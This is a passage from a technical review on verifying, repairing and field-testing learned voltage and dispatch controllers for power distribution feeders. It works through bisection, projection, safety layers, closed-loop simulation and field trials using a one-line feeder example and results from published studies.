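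The direct approach calculates the set of states the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. Each step usually encloses the reachable states in a box, which discards the relationships between state variables. Suppose two batteries hold 0.4 MWh each, and a policy always sells 0.2 MWh in total but splits it between them according to price. Each battery then holds between 0.2 and 0.4 MWh, and together they always hold 0.6 MWh. The box also contains the state in which both hold 0.2 MWh. The next step must include this unreachable state, so the method may find a violation that cannot happen. Marzari and colleagues report that the error grows with the number of steps, and that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks.

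A second approach requires a proof for only one time step. The tester finds a set of safe states and proves that, from any state in the set, the controller keeps the system in the set at the next step, whatever the loads are. Repeating the argument covers all later steps.

For example, if the local inverter from the reinforcement learning section has a slope of 25, a deviation d from nominal voltage becomes −0.25d + w at the next step, where w is the change caused by loads and sunshine. If d is within ±0.05 pu, then −0.25d is within ±0.0125 pu, so the voltage deviation stays within ±0.05 pu at every later step as long as w stays within ±0.0375 pu. With a second identical inverter at the same node, the factor becomes −1.5 and the proof fails.

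For a neural inverter rule, a verifier can check the same one-step condition over the whole band. On larger feeders, the safe set may not be a simple box. Li, Zhong and colleagues therefore enclose the set in a box and have the verifier prove that every point in the box either lies outside the set or has its next state inside the set.

The two inverters also show why a proof about each device is not enough. Marzari and colleagues list as an open question when checking each agent separately guarantees the safety of the group. Policies with memory are also difficult to check because their next action depends on an internal state built up from past observations, and current methods tend to include internal states that no real history could produce.

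When a proof fails, the tester may want to know where the policy acts unsafely. Some methods estimate the whole region of unsafe states, which shows developers where to collect more training data. Approximate methods can do this much faster than exact ones. In Marzari and colleagues' comparison on a collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based one covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

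### What is missing for unbalanced feeders

The dispatch results of Venzke, Chevalier, Giraud and their colleagues all come from balanced transmission systems. The nearest work on distribution covers simpler droop controllers, which have one slope per inverter, whereas a neural rule may have thousands of weights. *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, 2026) gives conditions under which droop-controlled inverters keep their reactive power inside a chosen set, and every voltage and inverter output within limits, even when attackers corrupt sensors and commands. It applies the same safe-set argument in simulation to a radial network with five customers.

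The first obstacle to extending the proofs to learned controllers on unbalanced feeders is the coupling between phases. With coupling, the linear model may overestimate or underestimate voltage, so it no longer gives a guaranteed upper bound. A verifier would need a proven limit on the model's error for the specific feeder.

Regulating transformers and switched capacitors are the next obstacle, since they change voltages in steps when a measurement crosses a threshold. Changes in switch positions also multiply the number of checks. The 8,500-node feeder that Nguyen and colleagues used has 1,036 switch arrangements within two changes of normal. Checking an upper and a lower voltage limit at every node in each arrangement takes about 17.6 million checks. At one second per check, a single machine would need 204 days.

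Attacks avoid these problems because they need only a simulator that can score one input at a time. A tester can run PGD through OpenDSS by changing each input slightly and repeating the power flow to see how the violation responds. On a feeder with 100 inputs, each step takes 101 power flows, so 50 steps from each of 100 starting points take about 500,000. The search can include regulators, unequal phases and any switch arrangement the tester chooses. The largest violation it finds does occur in the simulator, but the worst case may be larger.

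## Repairing infeasible dispatches and counting the cost

Verified bounds are still too loose to show that a learned controller is safe on a real feeder, so developers usually add a repair step. Repairs differ in how long they take, how much energy they waste and what information about the feeder they require.

The one-line feeder can illustrate them. Its plant has an inverter rated at 1.2 pu, and the sun currently provides 1.06 pu. The controller proposes to inject all of it, with no reactive power. Suppose the repair checks proposals with the simplified voltage formula. Because r and x are both 0.05 pu, the voltage then stays at or below 1.05 pu whenever

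P + Q ≤ 1.025.

The proposal gives 1.06, so it fails the check.

### Clipping and other formulas

Clipping each setpoint to its device's range takes almost no time, and it always meets the device limits if the available sunlight and each battery's charge are known. But it doesn't account for voltages and currents, and it can even cause a violation. Suppose the sun is stronger and the controller outputs P = 1.19, Q = −0.25. The voltage would be fine because P + Q is 0.94, but the inverter would have to deliver 1.216 pu of apparent power, which is above its rating. Trimming the reactive power to fit the rating changes Q to −0.155 and raises P + Q to 1.035, which breaks the voltage limit. The network check therefore has to come after clipping.

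A formula can also enforce a single limit that several devices share. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) gives one for transmission dispatch, where total generation must equal demand. If the total is too high, every generator moves the same fraction of the way down to its minimum. The same formula could cap a feeder's total export. If two plants with minimums of zero propose 0.8 and 0.5 pu and the cap is 1.0 pu, each reduces its output by 23%. The formula works whenever the plants can reduce their output enough to meet the cap, but it does not enforce voltage limits at individual nodes.

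### The nearest feasible point

Nearest-point projection uses a solver to search for the feasible dispatch closest to the proposal. The solver minimises the squared distance between the two, subject to the power flow equations and every limit. On the one-line feeder, active and reactive power affect the voltage equally, so the solver changes both by the same amount. It returns P = 1.0425 and Q = −0.0175, so the plant's output falls by 17.5 kW on the 1 MVA base.

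The nearest dispatch that meets the limit is not the cheapest. Keeping P at 1.06 and setting Q to −0.035 also meets the limit and wastes no solar power, but is further from the proposal. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) therefore adds the generation cost to the solver's objective.

If the solver converges, the dispatch is feasible in the solver's model of the grid. But projecting with the full power flow equations is nearly as hard as the original optimisation, so the solver may be slow or fail. Chen and colleagues tested their method on a 9,241-bus transmission system. The projection took 5 seconds, while IPOPT took 8 seconds to solve the original problem. Replacing the projection with a power flow cut the time to 0.2 seconds but left generators outside their reactive power limits. The largest excess in each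 case averaged 0.66 pu, or 66 Mvar. The optimality gap was 0.07% with the projection and 0.60% without it.

Projection is much easier when the feasible set is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible. *Pinet* (2025) describes a network layer whose output always lies in such a set. The set defined by the power flow equations is not convex, so a feeder controller could use this layer only with a convex simplification of its feasible region.

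### Bisection towards a safe point

Bisection needs one dispatch that is already known to be feasible, called the safe point. It tests the midpoint between the proposal and the safe point, keeps the half of the line that contains the limit, and repeats. With a safe point of 0.90 pu and no reactive power, the steps on the one-line feeder are:

| Step | Injection tested (pu) | Result | Remaining range (pu) |
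|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | Feasible | 0.98–1.06 |
| 2 | 1.02 | Feasible | 1.02–1.06 |
| 3 | 1.04 | Voltage too high | 1.02–1.04 |
| 4 | 1.03 | Voltage too high | 1.02–1.03 |
| 5 | 1.025 | Feasible, exactly at the limit | 1.025–1.03 |

The repair returns 1.025 pu, so the plant loses 35 kW of output. Each step requires one power flow calculation and halves the search range, which is narrower than 0.0002 pu after ten steps.

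Bisection returns either the safe point or a dispatch that has passed the check, so the result is feasible whenever the safe point is, even if the feasible set has holes. The energy wasted depends on where the safe point lies. If the safe point also absorbed 0.10 pu of reactive power, the line towards it would reach the limit at P = 1.0385, and the plant would lose about 21.5 kW instead of 35 kW.

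The result also depends on the equations used to check the dispatch. Under the full DistFlow equations, the feeder accepts up to 1.078 pu, so the original proposal of 1.06 pu was feasible and the repair wasted 35 kW. At a minimum voltage limit, the simplified formula errs the other way and may pass a dispatch that violates the limit.

The hard part is finding a safe point for every combination of load and sunshine. *Homeomorphic Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Constrained Optimization* (Liang, Chen and Low, 2024) develops a bisection repair for sets that can be smoothly deformed into a ball, which excludes sets with holes. *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility for Optimization* (Liang and Chen, 2025) extends bisection to more general sets. Zhu and colleagues object that this method gets the safe point from a second network,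 whose output is not guaranteed to be feasible.

Their own safe point comes from a linear rule:

safe dispatch = W × (loads and available solar power) + w.

On the one-line feeder, such a rule could be "inject 85% of the available solar power", which gives 0.90 pu when 1.06 pu is available. To calculate W and w, Zhu and colleagues first build a convex region that lies entirely inside the feasible set. They set lower and upper bounds on the current in every line and use them to derive the highest and lowest voltage possible at each node. A dispatch is in the region only if even these extremes stay within the limits. They then use robust optimisation to look for the W and w that keep the safe dispatch inside the region, with the largest possible margin, for every input in a stated range. The optimisation runs once, before the controller is in use, and afterwards finding the safe point takes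 only a matrix multiplication.

The proof assumes a balanced radial feeder with a fixed substation voltage and covers only inputs inside the stated range. On the one-line feeder, the 85% rule is safe up to 1.2 pu of available sun, where it injects 1.02 pu. At 1.3 pu it injects 1.105 pu and breaks the limit. Raising the substation voltage to 1.03 pu cuts the permitted injection to 0.416 pu, so the safe point of 0.90 also becomes unsafe. Bisection would then reject every point it tested and still return 0.90. Running a power flow on the safe point would detect this.

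### Bisection on 33- and 129-bus feeders

Zhu and colleagues published their test in May 2026. The objective was to minimise line losses and curtailed solar power. They varied the inputs within 25% of their nominal values to create 7,000 cases for each feeder and kept 1,000 of them for testing. The table compares a plain network trained to imitate the solver, a network trained with penalties, and two ways of repairing the second network's dispatches.

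| Feeder | Method | Feasibility rate | Optimality gap | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33-bus | Plain network | 47.7% | 0.08% | none |
| 33-bus | Penalty training | 87.2% | 1.71% | none |
| 33-bus | Penalty training, nearest point by IPOPT | 100% | 1.89% | 89.4 ms |
| 33-bus | Penalty training, bisection | 100% | 1.95% | 3.2 ms |
| 129-bus | Plain network | 8.8% | 0.43% | none |
| 129-bus | Penalty training | 69.4% | 3.19% | none |
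| 129-bus | Penalty training, nearest point by IPOPT | 100% | 3.37% | 158.8 ms |
| 129-bus | Penalty training, bisection | 100% | 3.72% | 7.1 ms |

Bisection was 28 times faster than the solver on the smaller feeder and 22 times faster on the larger one. The gaps for the unrepaired networks include infeasible dispatches, whose costs can be misleadingly low.

Most of the lost performance came from penalty training. On the 129-bus feeder, it raised the gap by 2.76 percentage points, while bisection added 0.53. About 31% of the dispatches needed repair, so each bisection added about 1.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 for each repair that used the nearest point. Zhu and colleagues did not report repairing the plain network's dispatches. About 91% of them would have needed repair on the larger feeder, but the results might have been closer to the optimum. That approach would be worth testing,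 since a repair takes 7 ms.

The test cases came from the same ±25% range as the training cases, so the results don't show what happens outside it.

### Correction with power flow feedback

Another kind of repair needs no safe point. It runs a power flow on the proposed dispatch, measures the violations, and calculates how each setpoint affects them. It then moves the setpoints in the direction that reduces the violations fastest, and repeats. Afrin and Ardakanian choose each step so that it would remove the whole violation if the effects were linear. The effects are linear in the simplified formula, so one step on the one-line feeder reaches the nearest feasible point, P = 1.0425, Q = −0.0175. The repair usually needs more steps with the full equations or with several limits at once. It stops when a dispatch meets every limit, when a power flow fails to converge, or after 40 power flows.

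*FSNet* (2025) uses a related idea. After the network makes a prediction, gradient steps reduce the violation of the equations and the limits together. MIT's *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility* (2025) describes this step as a guarantee that the solution can be deployed, but the proof depends on assumptions about the smoothness of the problem. Afrin and Ardakanian measured a feasibility rate of 94.6% for FSNet under light load. They suggest that FSNet and the other methods they tested lack feedback from the voltages and currents that the chosen setpoints produce.

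*HardNet++* (2026) has a similar limitation. It proves that repeated projection steps converge to the feasible set under certain assumptions, but a controller has to stop after a finite number of steps, when the dispatch may still slightly violate a limit.

In the 14-bus transmission test described earlier, two of the three predictors fell to 0% feasibility under some shifts, and the correction brought all three to 100%. The averages below cover the training conditions and four kinds of shift, and the times include the final power flow check.

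| Method | Feasible before correction | Feasible after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepOPF | 46.0% | 100% | 32.8 ms | 69.6 ms |
| Physics-informed network | 21.4% | 100% | 29.0 ms | 67.8 ms |
| FSNet | 98.8% | 100% | 63.7 ms | 64.2 ms |
| Conventional solver | 100% | not needed | 219.7 ms | not needed |

Afrin and Ardakanian compared dispatch costs with the cheapest of five solver runs from different starting points. After correction, DeepOPF's dispatches cost 4% more on average, the physics-informed network's 1% more and FSNet's 10% more.

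They acknowledge that the study covers only one small network, four artificial shifts and selected trained models. They also acknowledge that the correction ignores cost, may reach a point where the power flow has no solution, and isn't guaranteed to find a feasible dispatch within 40 power flows. They leave open what the controller should do when the correction fails. On a feeder, regulating transformers and switched capacitors would add another difficulty, because a gradient doesn't predict their voltage steps.

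### Correction from live measurements

Measurements from the feeder can replace the power flow calculation. The controller sends setpoints, measures the resulting voltages and adjusts. Suppose the far end of the one-line feeder reads 1.053 pu and each adjustment removes half the remaining excess. With a measurement every 10 seconds, the voltage falls to about 1.0504 pu after 30 seconds. The controller needs no data on the homes' loads, since the voltage reflects them.

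*Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees* tests this approach in simulation on a 93-node, 20 kV network with 84 solar inverters and voltage measurements at ten nodes. At each step, a small optimisation would normally decide how to change the setpoints. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate it, which cut the time from 116 ms to 2.6 ms. IPOPT took 771 ms to solve the full problem.

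The guarantee limits the violation to the sum of the measurement error, twice the error of the linear grid model and a term proportional to the network's training error. If this sum were 0.003 pu, the developer could train the controller with a limit of 1.047 pu to keep the true voltage below 1.05 pu. The proof assumes that loads stay constant, that the feeder starts within the limits and that the network receives only inputs like those in its training data.

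Loads and sunshine change between measurements, and the simulated voltage briefly rose slightly above 1.05 pu. A network trained to directly predict the optimal dispatch exceeded the limit more often, even with 80,000 training examples instead of 60,000. It also had the lowest cost, because it curtailed less solar power than the limits required.

Live correction reacts only after customers have experienced the violation, so it suits small, short excursions better than a command that could overload a transformer. It also depends on fresh measurements, and delayed ones can make the corrections oscillate.

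### A safe region computed in advance

Engineers can also calculate a region of safe setpoints before operation begins. At run time, the controller checks whether a proposed setpoint lies inside the region and, if not, moves it to the region's surface. This repair is very fast because it needs no power flow calculation. *On the Feasibility Guarantees of Deep Reinforcement Learning Solutions* (2023) used this method for reinforcement learning on three distribution test systems. Its region, called a feasibility diamond, is a many-sided convex shape that fits inside the limits set by the power flow equations.

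A region that lies inside the true limits guarantees feasibility as long as the feeder matches the model used to calculate the region, but it also excludes some feasible dispatches. On the one-line feeder, the region P + Q ≤ 1.025 excludes injections between 1.025 and 1.078 pu, about 5% of the plant's permitted output. The loss is larger if one region has to cover many load levels. When homes at the far end draw 0.3 pu, the plant can inject 1.378 pu, but a fixed region that must also be safe when the homes draw nothing limits it to 1.078 pu, 22% less. Engineers can make the region depend on the load, but then the controller needs reliable load data. They also have to recalculate the region after any change in switches, voltage settings or line data.

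### Safety layers for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a step that repairs the policy's actions before they reach the grid is called a safety layer or shield. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou, 2025) describes one that needs no grid data from the utility. Five buildings on a 33-bus feeder each have a solar plant, a 25 kWh battery and some flexible load. A linear model, fitted to simulated power flows, predicts all 33 voltages from the buildings' actions. The safety layer then finds the set of actions closest to the policy's whose predicted voltages are within limits.

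In a one-week test, the policy with the safety layer had no voltage violations, while two policies trained with penalties had one and three. Its net benefit was 12% below that of a schedule calculated with perfect hindsight, compared with 15% and 16% for the others. This is weak evidence because violations were rare under every policy and the batteries could deliver only 5 kW each. The linear model's average error was 0.0014 pu, and Mylonas and colleagues describe no margin to cover it, so a proposal moved exactly to the predicted limit may slightly exceed the real one.

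Switching actions have no nearest neighbour, so a shield for them needs a different rule. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), the shield simulates each action one step ahead on a transmission grid. If the action would load any line above 98% of its rating, the shield blocks it and does nothing instead. This fails when doing nothing also leaves a line overloaded.

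A repair that looks only one step ahead also misses the battery problem. On the evening described earlier, selling the battery's whole charge at 18:00 breaks no limit, so the repair allows it, and the battery has nothing left to discharge at 20:00. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which an action is safe only if some policy can still meet every constraint at all later steps. Under that definition, the battery would have to keep 0.1 MWh until the evening peak, and the repair would need a load forecast to determine this.

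A safety layer can also hide a bad policy. Suppose the plant on the one-line feeder uses no reactive power. The safety layer then corrects proposals of 1.06, 1.10 and 1.20 pu to 1.025 pu, and all three earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no reason to prefer the smallest excess. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. The usual remedy is a reward penalty that grows with the size of the correction, and the 2023 feasibility-diamond study found that a mild penalty of this kind worked best. Akter and Nazaripouya also trained the policy on the corrected actions.

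### Handing the case to a full solver

The last option is to solve the whole OPF, either from scratch or using the proposal as a starting point. If the solver converges, the dispatch is feasible in the solver's model and usually cheap. But the solver may stop at a poor local optimum. In Afrin and Ardakanian's tests, the dispatch from a single run cost 13% more on average than the best of five. The solver may also fail to find a feasible dispatch when one exists.

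Every design needs a final fallback that requires no calculation. Returning to a safe point works if it is still valid. Switching off all solar output prevents overvoltage on a sunny afternoon, but it can cause undervoltage when homes depend on that power. In an hour with no feasible dispatch, the best fallback is the dispatch with the smallest violation.

### The average time per dispatch

A controller with a repair step takes, on average,

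inference time + check time + infeasible share × repair time.

On Zhu and colleagues' 129-bus feeder, inference takes 1.2 ms and 30.6% of the penalty-trained network's dispatches are infeasible. If their repair times are averages per repaired case, and ignoring the check, the total is

1.2 + 0.306 × 158.8 ≈ 50 ms with the solver, and

1.2 + 0.306 × 7.1 ≈ 3.4 ms with bisection.

If the times are instead averages over all test cases, the totals are 160 and 8.3 ms. The check should add little to these totals, since bisection runs several power flows in 7.1 ms.

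The choice of network also depends on the repair method. By the same formula, if the plain network's dispatches took as long to repair as the penalty-trained network's, the plain network would need 146 ms per case with the solver but only 7.7 ms with bisection. Penalty training therefore saves a lot of time when repairs are slow and very little when they are fast, and it raises the cost of the dispatch in both cases.

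The share of infeasible dispatches changes with conditions, so the average solution time does too. In Afrin and Ardakanian's tests, correction added 36.8 ms to DeepOPF's average time when 54% of cases needed it, or about 68 ms per corrected case. Under training conditions, no case needed correction, so the average would stay near 33 ms. Under light load, every case did, and the average would rise to about 100 ms if all corrections took equally long. That is still less than half the conventional solver's time. But Chen and colleagues' controller, which used its projection on every case, took more than half as long as IPOPT. If repairs are frequent and slow, a conventional solver may be the simpler choice.

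### Lost energy and slow cases

The repairs give different results for the same proposal on the one-line feeder, P = 1.06 and Q = 0.

| Repair | P (pu) | Q (pu) | Solar power lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the safe point | 0.900 | 0 | 160 kW |
| Bisection towards the safe point | 1.025 | 0 | 35 kW |
| Nearest feasible point | 1.0425 | −0.0175 | 17.5 kW |
| Full solver, least curtailment | 1.060 | −0.035 | 0 |

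If the controller made this proposal for 500 hours a year, bisection would waste 17.5 MWh of solar output and the nearest point 8.75 MWh. The full solver would waste none, but it would have the inverter absorb more reactive power, which slightly increases the current and the line losses.

In *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, Johnson and Shin (2026) calculate a best-case repair cost. For a given approximate dispatch, they estimate the smallest number of generators that must change their active power to restore feasibility, then find the cheapest dispatch in which only those generators change it. Reactive power and voltages can change freely, so real repairs may cost more. On a public collection of transmission systems, repairing dispatches from the linear DC-OPF raised costs by 1.10% on average and changed the active power of generators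 that make up 15.6% of total capacity.

They also repaired AC solutions from a solver that had stopped slightly early, at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸. Repairing these still moved 6.1% of capacity, at an extra cost of 0.42%. A small numerical error can therefore lead to a noticeable repair cost when only a few devices may move. Johnson and Shin did not test learned controllers, but their method works for any approximate dispatch, so a tester could use it to see how far a fast repair is from the best one. On a feeder, the number of devices moved is the number of customers whose equipment the repair interrupts.

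Whether a dispatch arrives on time depends on the slowest cases, which average times don't show. Bisection has a known maximum time because the developer fixes the number of steps, and the power flow correction has one too. At 21 ms per power flow, as in the 93-node study, 40 power flows would take 0.84 seconds. A solver has no natural maximum, and Zhu and colleagues found that its times varied much more than bisection's, so it needs a time limit and a fallback.

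Any of these repairs is fast enough for one dispatch every five minutes. The difference in speed matters when an operator compares many possible conditions. Ten thousand cases on the 129-bus feeder would take about eight minutes with the solver repair and 34 seconds with bisection. A test report should give the median, 99th-percentile and longest repair times, and the number of cases that timed out.

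### Testing the controller and the repair together

Repaired dispatches will almost automatically score 100% feasibility if the same grid model is used to check them during the repair and to score them afterwards. Both Zhu and colleagues and Afrin and Ardakanian gave their repairs the correct model of the network. Using separate feeder data for the simulator and the repair, as in the test procedure described earlier, exposes errors that a shared model would hide. For example, if the line's true impedance is 20% higher than recorded, the repaired injection of 1.025 pu produces 1.057 pu at the far end.

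Testing with the repair on shows what customers would experience, but the tester should also run the controller with the repair off to see how much it depends on it. Suppose two controllers are both 100% feasible after repair, but one needs it in 2% of cases and the other in 90%. If the repair software failed, the first would rarely violate limits, while the second would violate them most of the time. The test should record how often the repair acts, how far it moves the setpoints and how often it fails. An adversarial attack should maximise the violation after repair, since the input that causes the worst violation without repair may be easy to correct.

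Dispatches that include batteries need to be tested over whole days. Suppose the repair on the one-line feeder prevents overvoltage by charging the battery at 0.2 pu from 11:00. An empty 0.4 MWh battery is full by 13:00, ignoring charging losses, while the sun is still strong. The repair then has to curtail solar power, and the neural network may receive a state of charge that was absent from its training data. A test that scores each interval separately, with the battery reset to its planned charge, would miss both effects.

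## Trials on a simulated and then a real feeder, and the decision to deploy

Offline scoring assumes that setpoints reach the devices immediately and that the devices follow them. A utility can check both assumptions before it lets the controller run a feeder. It can simulate a year of operation, connect the controller to real inverters in a laboratory, run it beside the existing controller without letting it act, and finally give it authority over a few devices.

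### A year of closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, each dispatch changes the simulated feeder, and the controller's next measurements reflect that change. The simulator carries battery charge, regulator positions and the age of every meter reading from one step to the next. Its steps should be shorter than the controller's, such as one minute instead of five, so that cloud cover and regulator positions can change between dispatches. Simulating a year in one-minute steps takes 525,600 power flows, or about three hours at 21 ms each, so the tester can repeat the year with late messages, lost commands or wrong line data.

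The shorter steps matter because a regulator can change the voltage between dispatches. Suppose the one-line feeder's substation transformer moves up one tap, typically 0.00625 pu. The largest permitted solar output falls from 1.078 to 0.940 pu. If the plant keeps its old setpoint of 1.078 pu until the next dispatch, the far-end voltage rises to 1.056 pu. A test that holds the substation voltage at 1.00 pu misses this violation.

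An acceptance test has to include every day, because a selection of days can make a controller look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues plotted daily results over twelve months on a 36-bus transmission system. Without control, the voltage violation ratio exceeded 0.3 on some days, while their learned method kept it near zero on almost all of them. But the 28 days shown for each month came from the weeks in which the learned method did best.

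Random splits can put nearly identical conditions in the training and test sets. *Improved Voltage Regulation with Optimal Design of Decentralized Volt-VAr Control* used load and solar data for all of 2024 from a Vermont feeder section with 1,072 nodes, 209 homes and 30 solar sites, and held back a random 10% for testing. That is reasonable for a rule with one slope per inverter, but if the split separates individual intervals, a neural network may be trained on 12:00 and tested on 12:05. Holding back whole weeks avoids this and keeps the intervals in order, which is necessary for testing control of batteries.

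The tester should run the feeder's existing control through the same year. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) compared a learned policy with an ordinary droop rule, both limited by the needs of the vehicles. Under mild loading, the feeder had 12 hours of undervoltage with the learned policy, 11 with the droop rule and 13 with no control. Under heavy loading, it had 17 hours in all three cases. The study counted an hour only if the average voltage across the feeder fell below 0.95 pu, so individual nodes may have been below that limit for longer.

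A feeder may also violate its limits before anyone adds a controller. *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets* (2026) replayed home batteries on a simulated feeder with 1,581 loads. On the day of Hurricane Beryl in July 2024, the feeder without batteries had overvoltage in 9.4% of quarter-hours and an overloaded line in 3.1%. With batteries at 30% penetration under a fixed 20% setting, the figures were 22.9% and 24.0%. The reference case without batteries shows that they did not cause all of these violations. Because that case already had violations, the study does not treat such changes as a test of grid compliance.

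*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (2026) uses a grid model from the German operator Schleswig-Holstein Netz and reports three useful measures: the reduction in violations compared with taking no action, the number of cases that still violate a limit, and the solar power curtailed compared with an OPF. It also counts the mistakes of a classifier that predicts violations. Missed violations matter most if the controller acts only when the classifier predicts one.

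### Real inverters on a simulated grid

A power-hardware-in-the-loop test connects physical devices, such as an inverter, to a simulated feeder. The simulator calculates the voltage at the inverter's node, and an amplifier applies that voltage to the real inverter. Sensors measure the current the inverter produces, the simulator uses it to update the feeder, and the cycle repeats many times a second. *OptiQU* (2026) describes a laboratory of this kind with solar inverters, chargers and batteries. The laboratory also emulates the communication channels between controllers and devices, and the project validates all its algorithms there before deploying them in the field.

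Communication is one of the main things this stage can test. In Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*, the engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora says that simulations capture a grid's dynamics but tend to miss communication problems. Sandia, a US government laboratory, connected an AI-based controller to commercial inverters and checked whether it still performed well when messages arrived late or data links slowed.

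Commands also pass through several programs before they reach a device, and each program can interpret them incorrectly. *Cloud-Based Interoperability in Residential Energy Systems* (2025) sent a new curve relating reactive power to voltage from the cloud to a gateway, which turned it into setpoints for an inverter. The inverter's reactive output changed after the update, confirming that the whole chain worked.

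An inverter may not follow its commands exactly. *Grid-Connected, Data-Driven Inverter Control, Theory to Hardware* (2025) reports a test in which one 25 kVA inverter on Munich's distribution grid received step changes in its setpoints. Active power followed without overshoot, but a slight mismatch in reactive power remained at the low setpoint. A larger mismatch could violate a limit. Suppose the controller on the one-line feeder orders P = 1.18 and Q = −0.0915, which puts the voltage exactly at the 1.05 pu limit. If the inverter's settings make it ignore reactive commands, the voltage rises to 1.054 pu, although the dispatch in the controller's log is feasible.

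"Tested on hardware" can describe much less than a trial on a real feeder. Springer Nature Communities' *Voltage regulation in PV-rich distribution networks* presents a neural network that runs on a programmable chip and computes its output in under a microsecond. The 33-bus feeder and its six solar plants are simulated, so the test doesn't show how real inverters respond. In *Wide area voltage optimisation for active distribution networks*, the laboratory test covered transformer overloads, while the elimination of all voltage violations was shown in a digital model of an area run by UK Power Networks.

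A laboratory has room for only a few devices, so the simulator models the rest of the feeder from the utility's data. If that data contains a wrong impedance or puts a house on the wrong phase, the error stays hidden until the controller receives measurements from the real feeder.

### Running beside the existing controller

In a parallel run, often called shadow mode, the learned controller receives live measurements and computes a dispatch, but the existing controller still operates the devices. Engineers can then see how often readings are missing, how old they are on arrival and whether the recorded switch positions are correct.

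The parallel run also tests the feeder model, because engineers can enter the dispatch in force into the model and compare the calculated voltages with the measured ones. Suppose the existing controller on the one-line feeder sets solar output to 0.80 pu. The far-end voltage calculated from the recorded line data is 1.038 pu, but if the true impedance is 20% higher, the meter reads 1.045 pu. Engineers can see this 0.007 pu difference while the feeder is still within its limits. If the learned controller had been operating the feeder and had set solar output to 1.078 pu, the voltage would have reached 1.059 pu.

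According to AI World, a 2024 study with New England's grid operator found that reinforcement-learning agents trained in simulation performed much worse when the network's layout changed or the network behaved differently from the simulation.

In a parallel run, the existing controller still operates the feeder, so engineers have to calculate how the feeder would respond to the learned controller's dispatch, preferably with the model corrected from the measurements. The charge in the real batteries also reflects the existing controller's decisions. Engineers can simulate a battery that follows the learned controller's commands, but its charge will drift away from that of the real one.

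The run should cover more than one season. If thirty days pass without a calculated violation, the violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% of days (the 95% upper confidence bound), and a thirty-day run in April would include no summer evening peak.

### Limited authority with a fallback

When the controller first acts on a live feeder, the utility can limit the damage by restricting how far the controller may move each device. On the one-line feeder, suppose the controller may change P and Q by at most 0.05 pu each from the existing controller's setpoint, and only while the voltage is below 1.045 pu. By the simplified formula, these changes can raise the voltage to at most 1.0498 pu if the load is unchanged. This bound holds however badly the neural network is trained, provided the line data are right. The restriction also limits the controller's benefit, so the utility can widen the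 range as evidence accumulates.

The fallback has to work when the control centre cannot reach the device. An inverter can store a local voltage rule and return to it if no valid command arrives within a set time. The utility should test this by deliberately cutting the connection, first at one device and then at all of them together, because the voltage can change sharply when many inverters change mode at once.

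Live operation shows how customers, regulators and devices from different manufacturers respond together, and how the controller affects equipment wear. In the UK Power Networks model, the optimiser reduced how often regulating transformers switched by about 68%. A controller that kept voltages in range by switching these transformers more often could pass every voltage test and still shorten their lives.

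A trial must run for enough days to separate the controller's effect from the weather's. Suppose a day's highest voltage varies with a standard deviation of 0.006 pu, and is 0.010 pu lower on a day with the controller than on a day without it. A useless controller would produce a difference at least that large in about 12% of such pairs. If the average difference over ten pairs were also 0.010 pu, a useless controller would match it in only about one in 10,000 such trials. The utility can collect this evidence cheaply by dividing the trial into pairs of consecutive days and running the controller on one randomly chosen day of each pair.

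### What field trials have reported

There is very little published field evidence on learned controllers in distribution networks. Few trials report violations at all, and none of the three below gives a count.

| Trial | What acted | Duration | Devices | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, Lubbock, Texas | AI-based controller for inverters and other devices | One day on, one day off | Not given | Not given |
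| Munich, 2025 | Data-driven control inside an inverter | Short step tests | One, 25 kVA | Not measured |
| Chubu Electric, Nagano, Japan | AI that advises operators on a regional transmission grid | Since 16 May 2023 | Not given | Not given |

Sandia's trial is the closest to feeder dispatch. After laboratory tests, the team connected the controller to operating equipment at a wind research site and then to a microgrid at Texas Tech University that includes a data centre. Voltage at the site typically ran about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. Darbali-Zamora says the improvement is visible in a comparison of voltage graphs from two days. The comparison supports the claim that the controller can lower a persistently high voltage, but it gives no violation rate, and the two days could differ for other reasons. The release is undated but mentions the Genesis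 Mission, a federal AI programme that began in November 2025.

The longest experience comes from transmission. Chubu Electric's grid company calculated optimal settings for a year of historical data and trained AI models on them, according to *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* (Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki, 2026). The models now use live data to suggest settings for generator voltages, transformer taps and reactive power equipment. The developers conclude that operators can achieve optimal voltage control with the models' help. Because operators take part, this experience provides little evidence of how the models would perform alone.

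Conventional controllers have gone further than learned ones on distribution grids. An earlier project at Sandia National Laboratories took a forecasting and optimisation system through hardware tests to a live network with a 684 kVA solar plant. *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (2023) describes another controller on a real distribution grid. The Chicago utility ComEd is demonstrating commercial software that manages solar plants and batteries during abnormal grid conditions, according to DISTRIBUTECH's *Voltage Management Demonstration Project* (2026). These projects show that the communications and devices can support central control, which a learned controller also needs.

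### An acceptance record for an invented feeder

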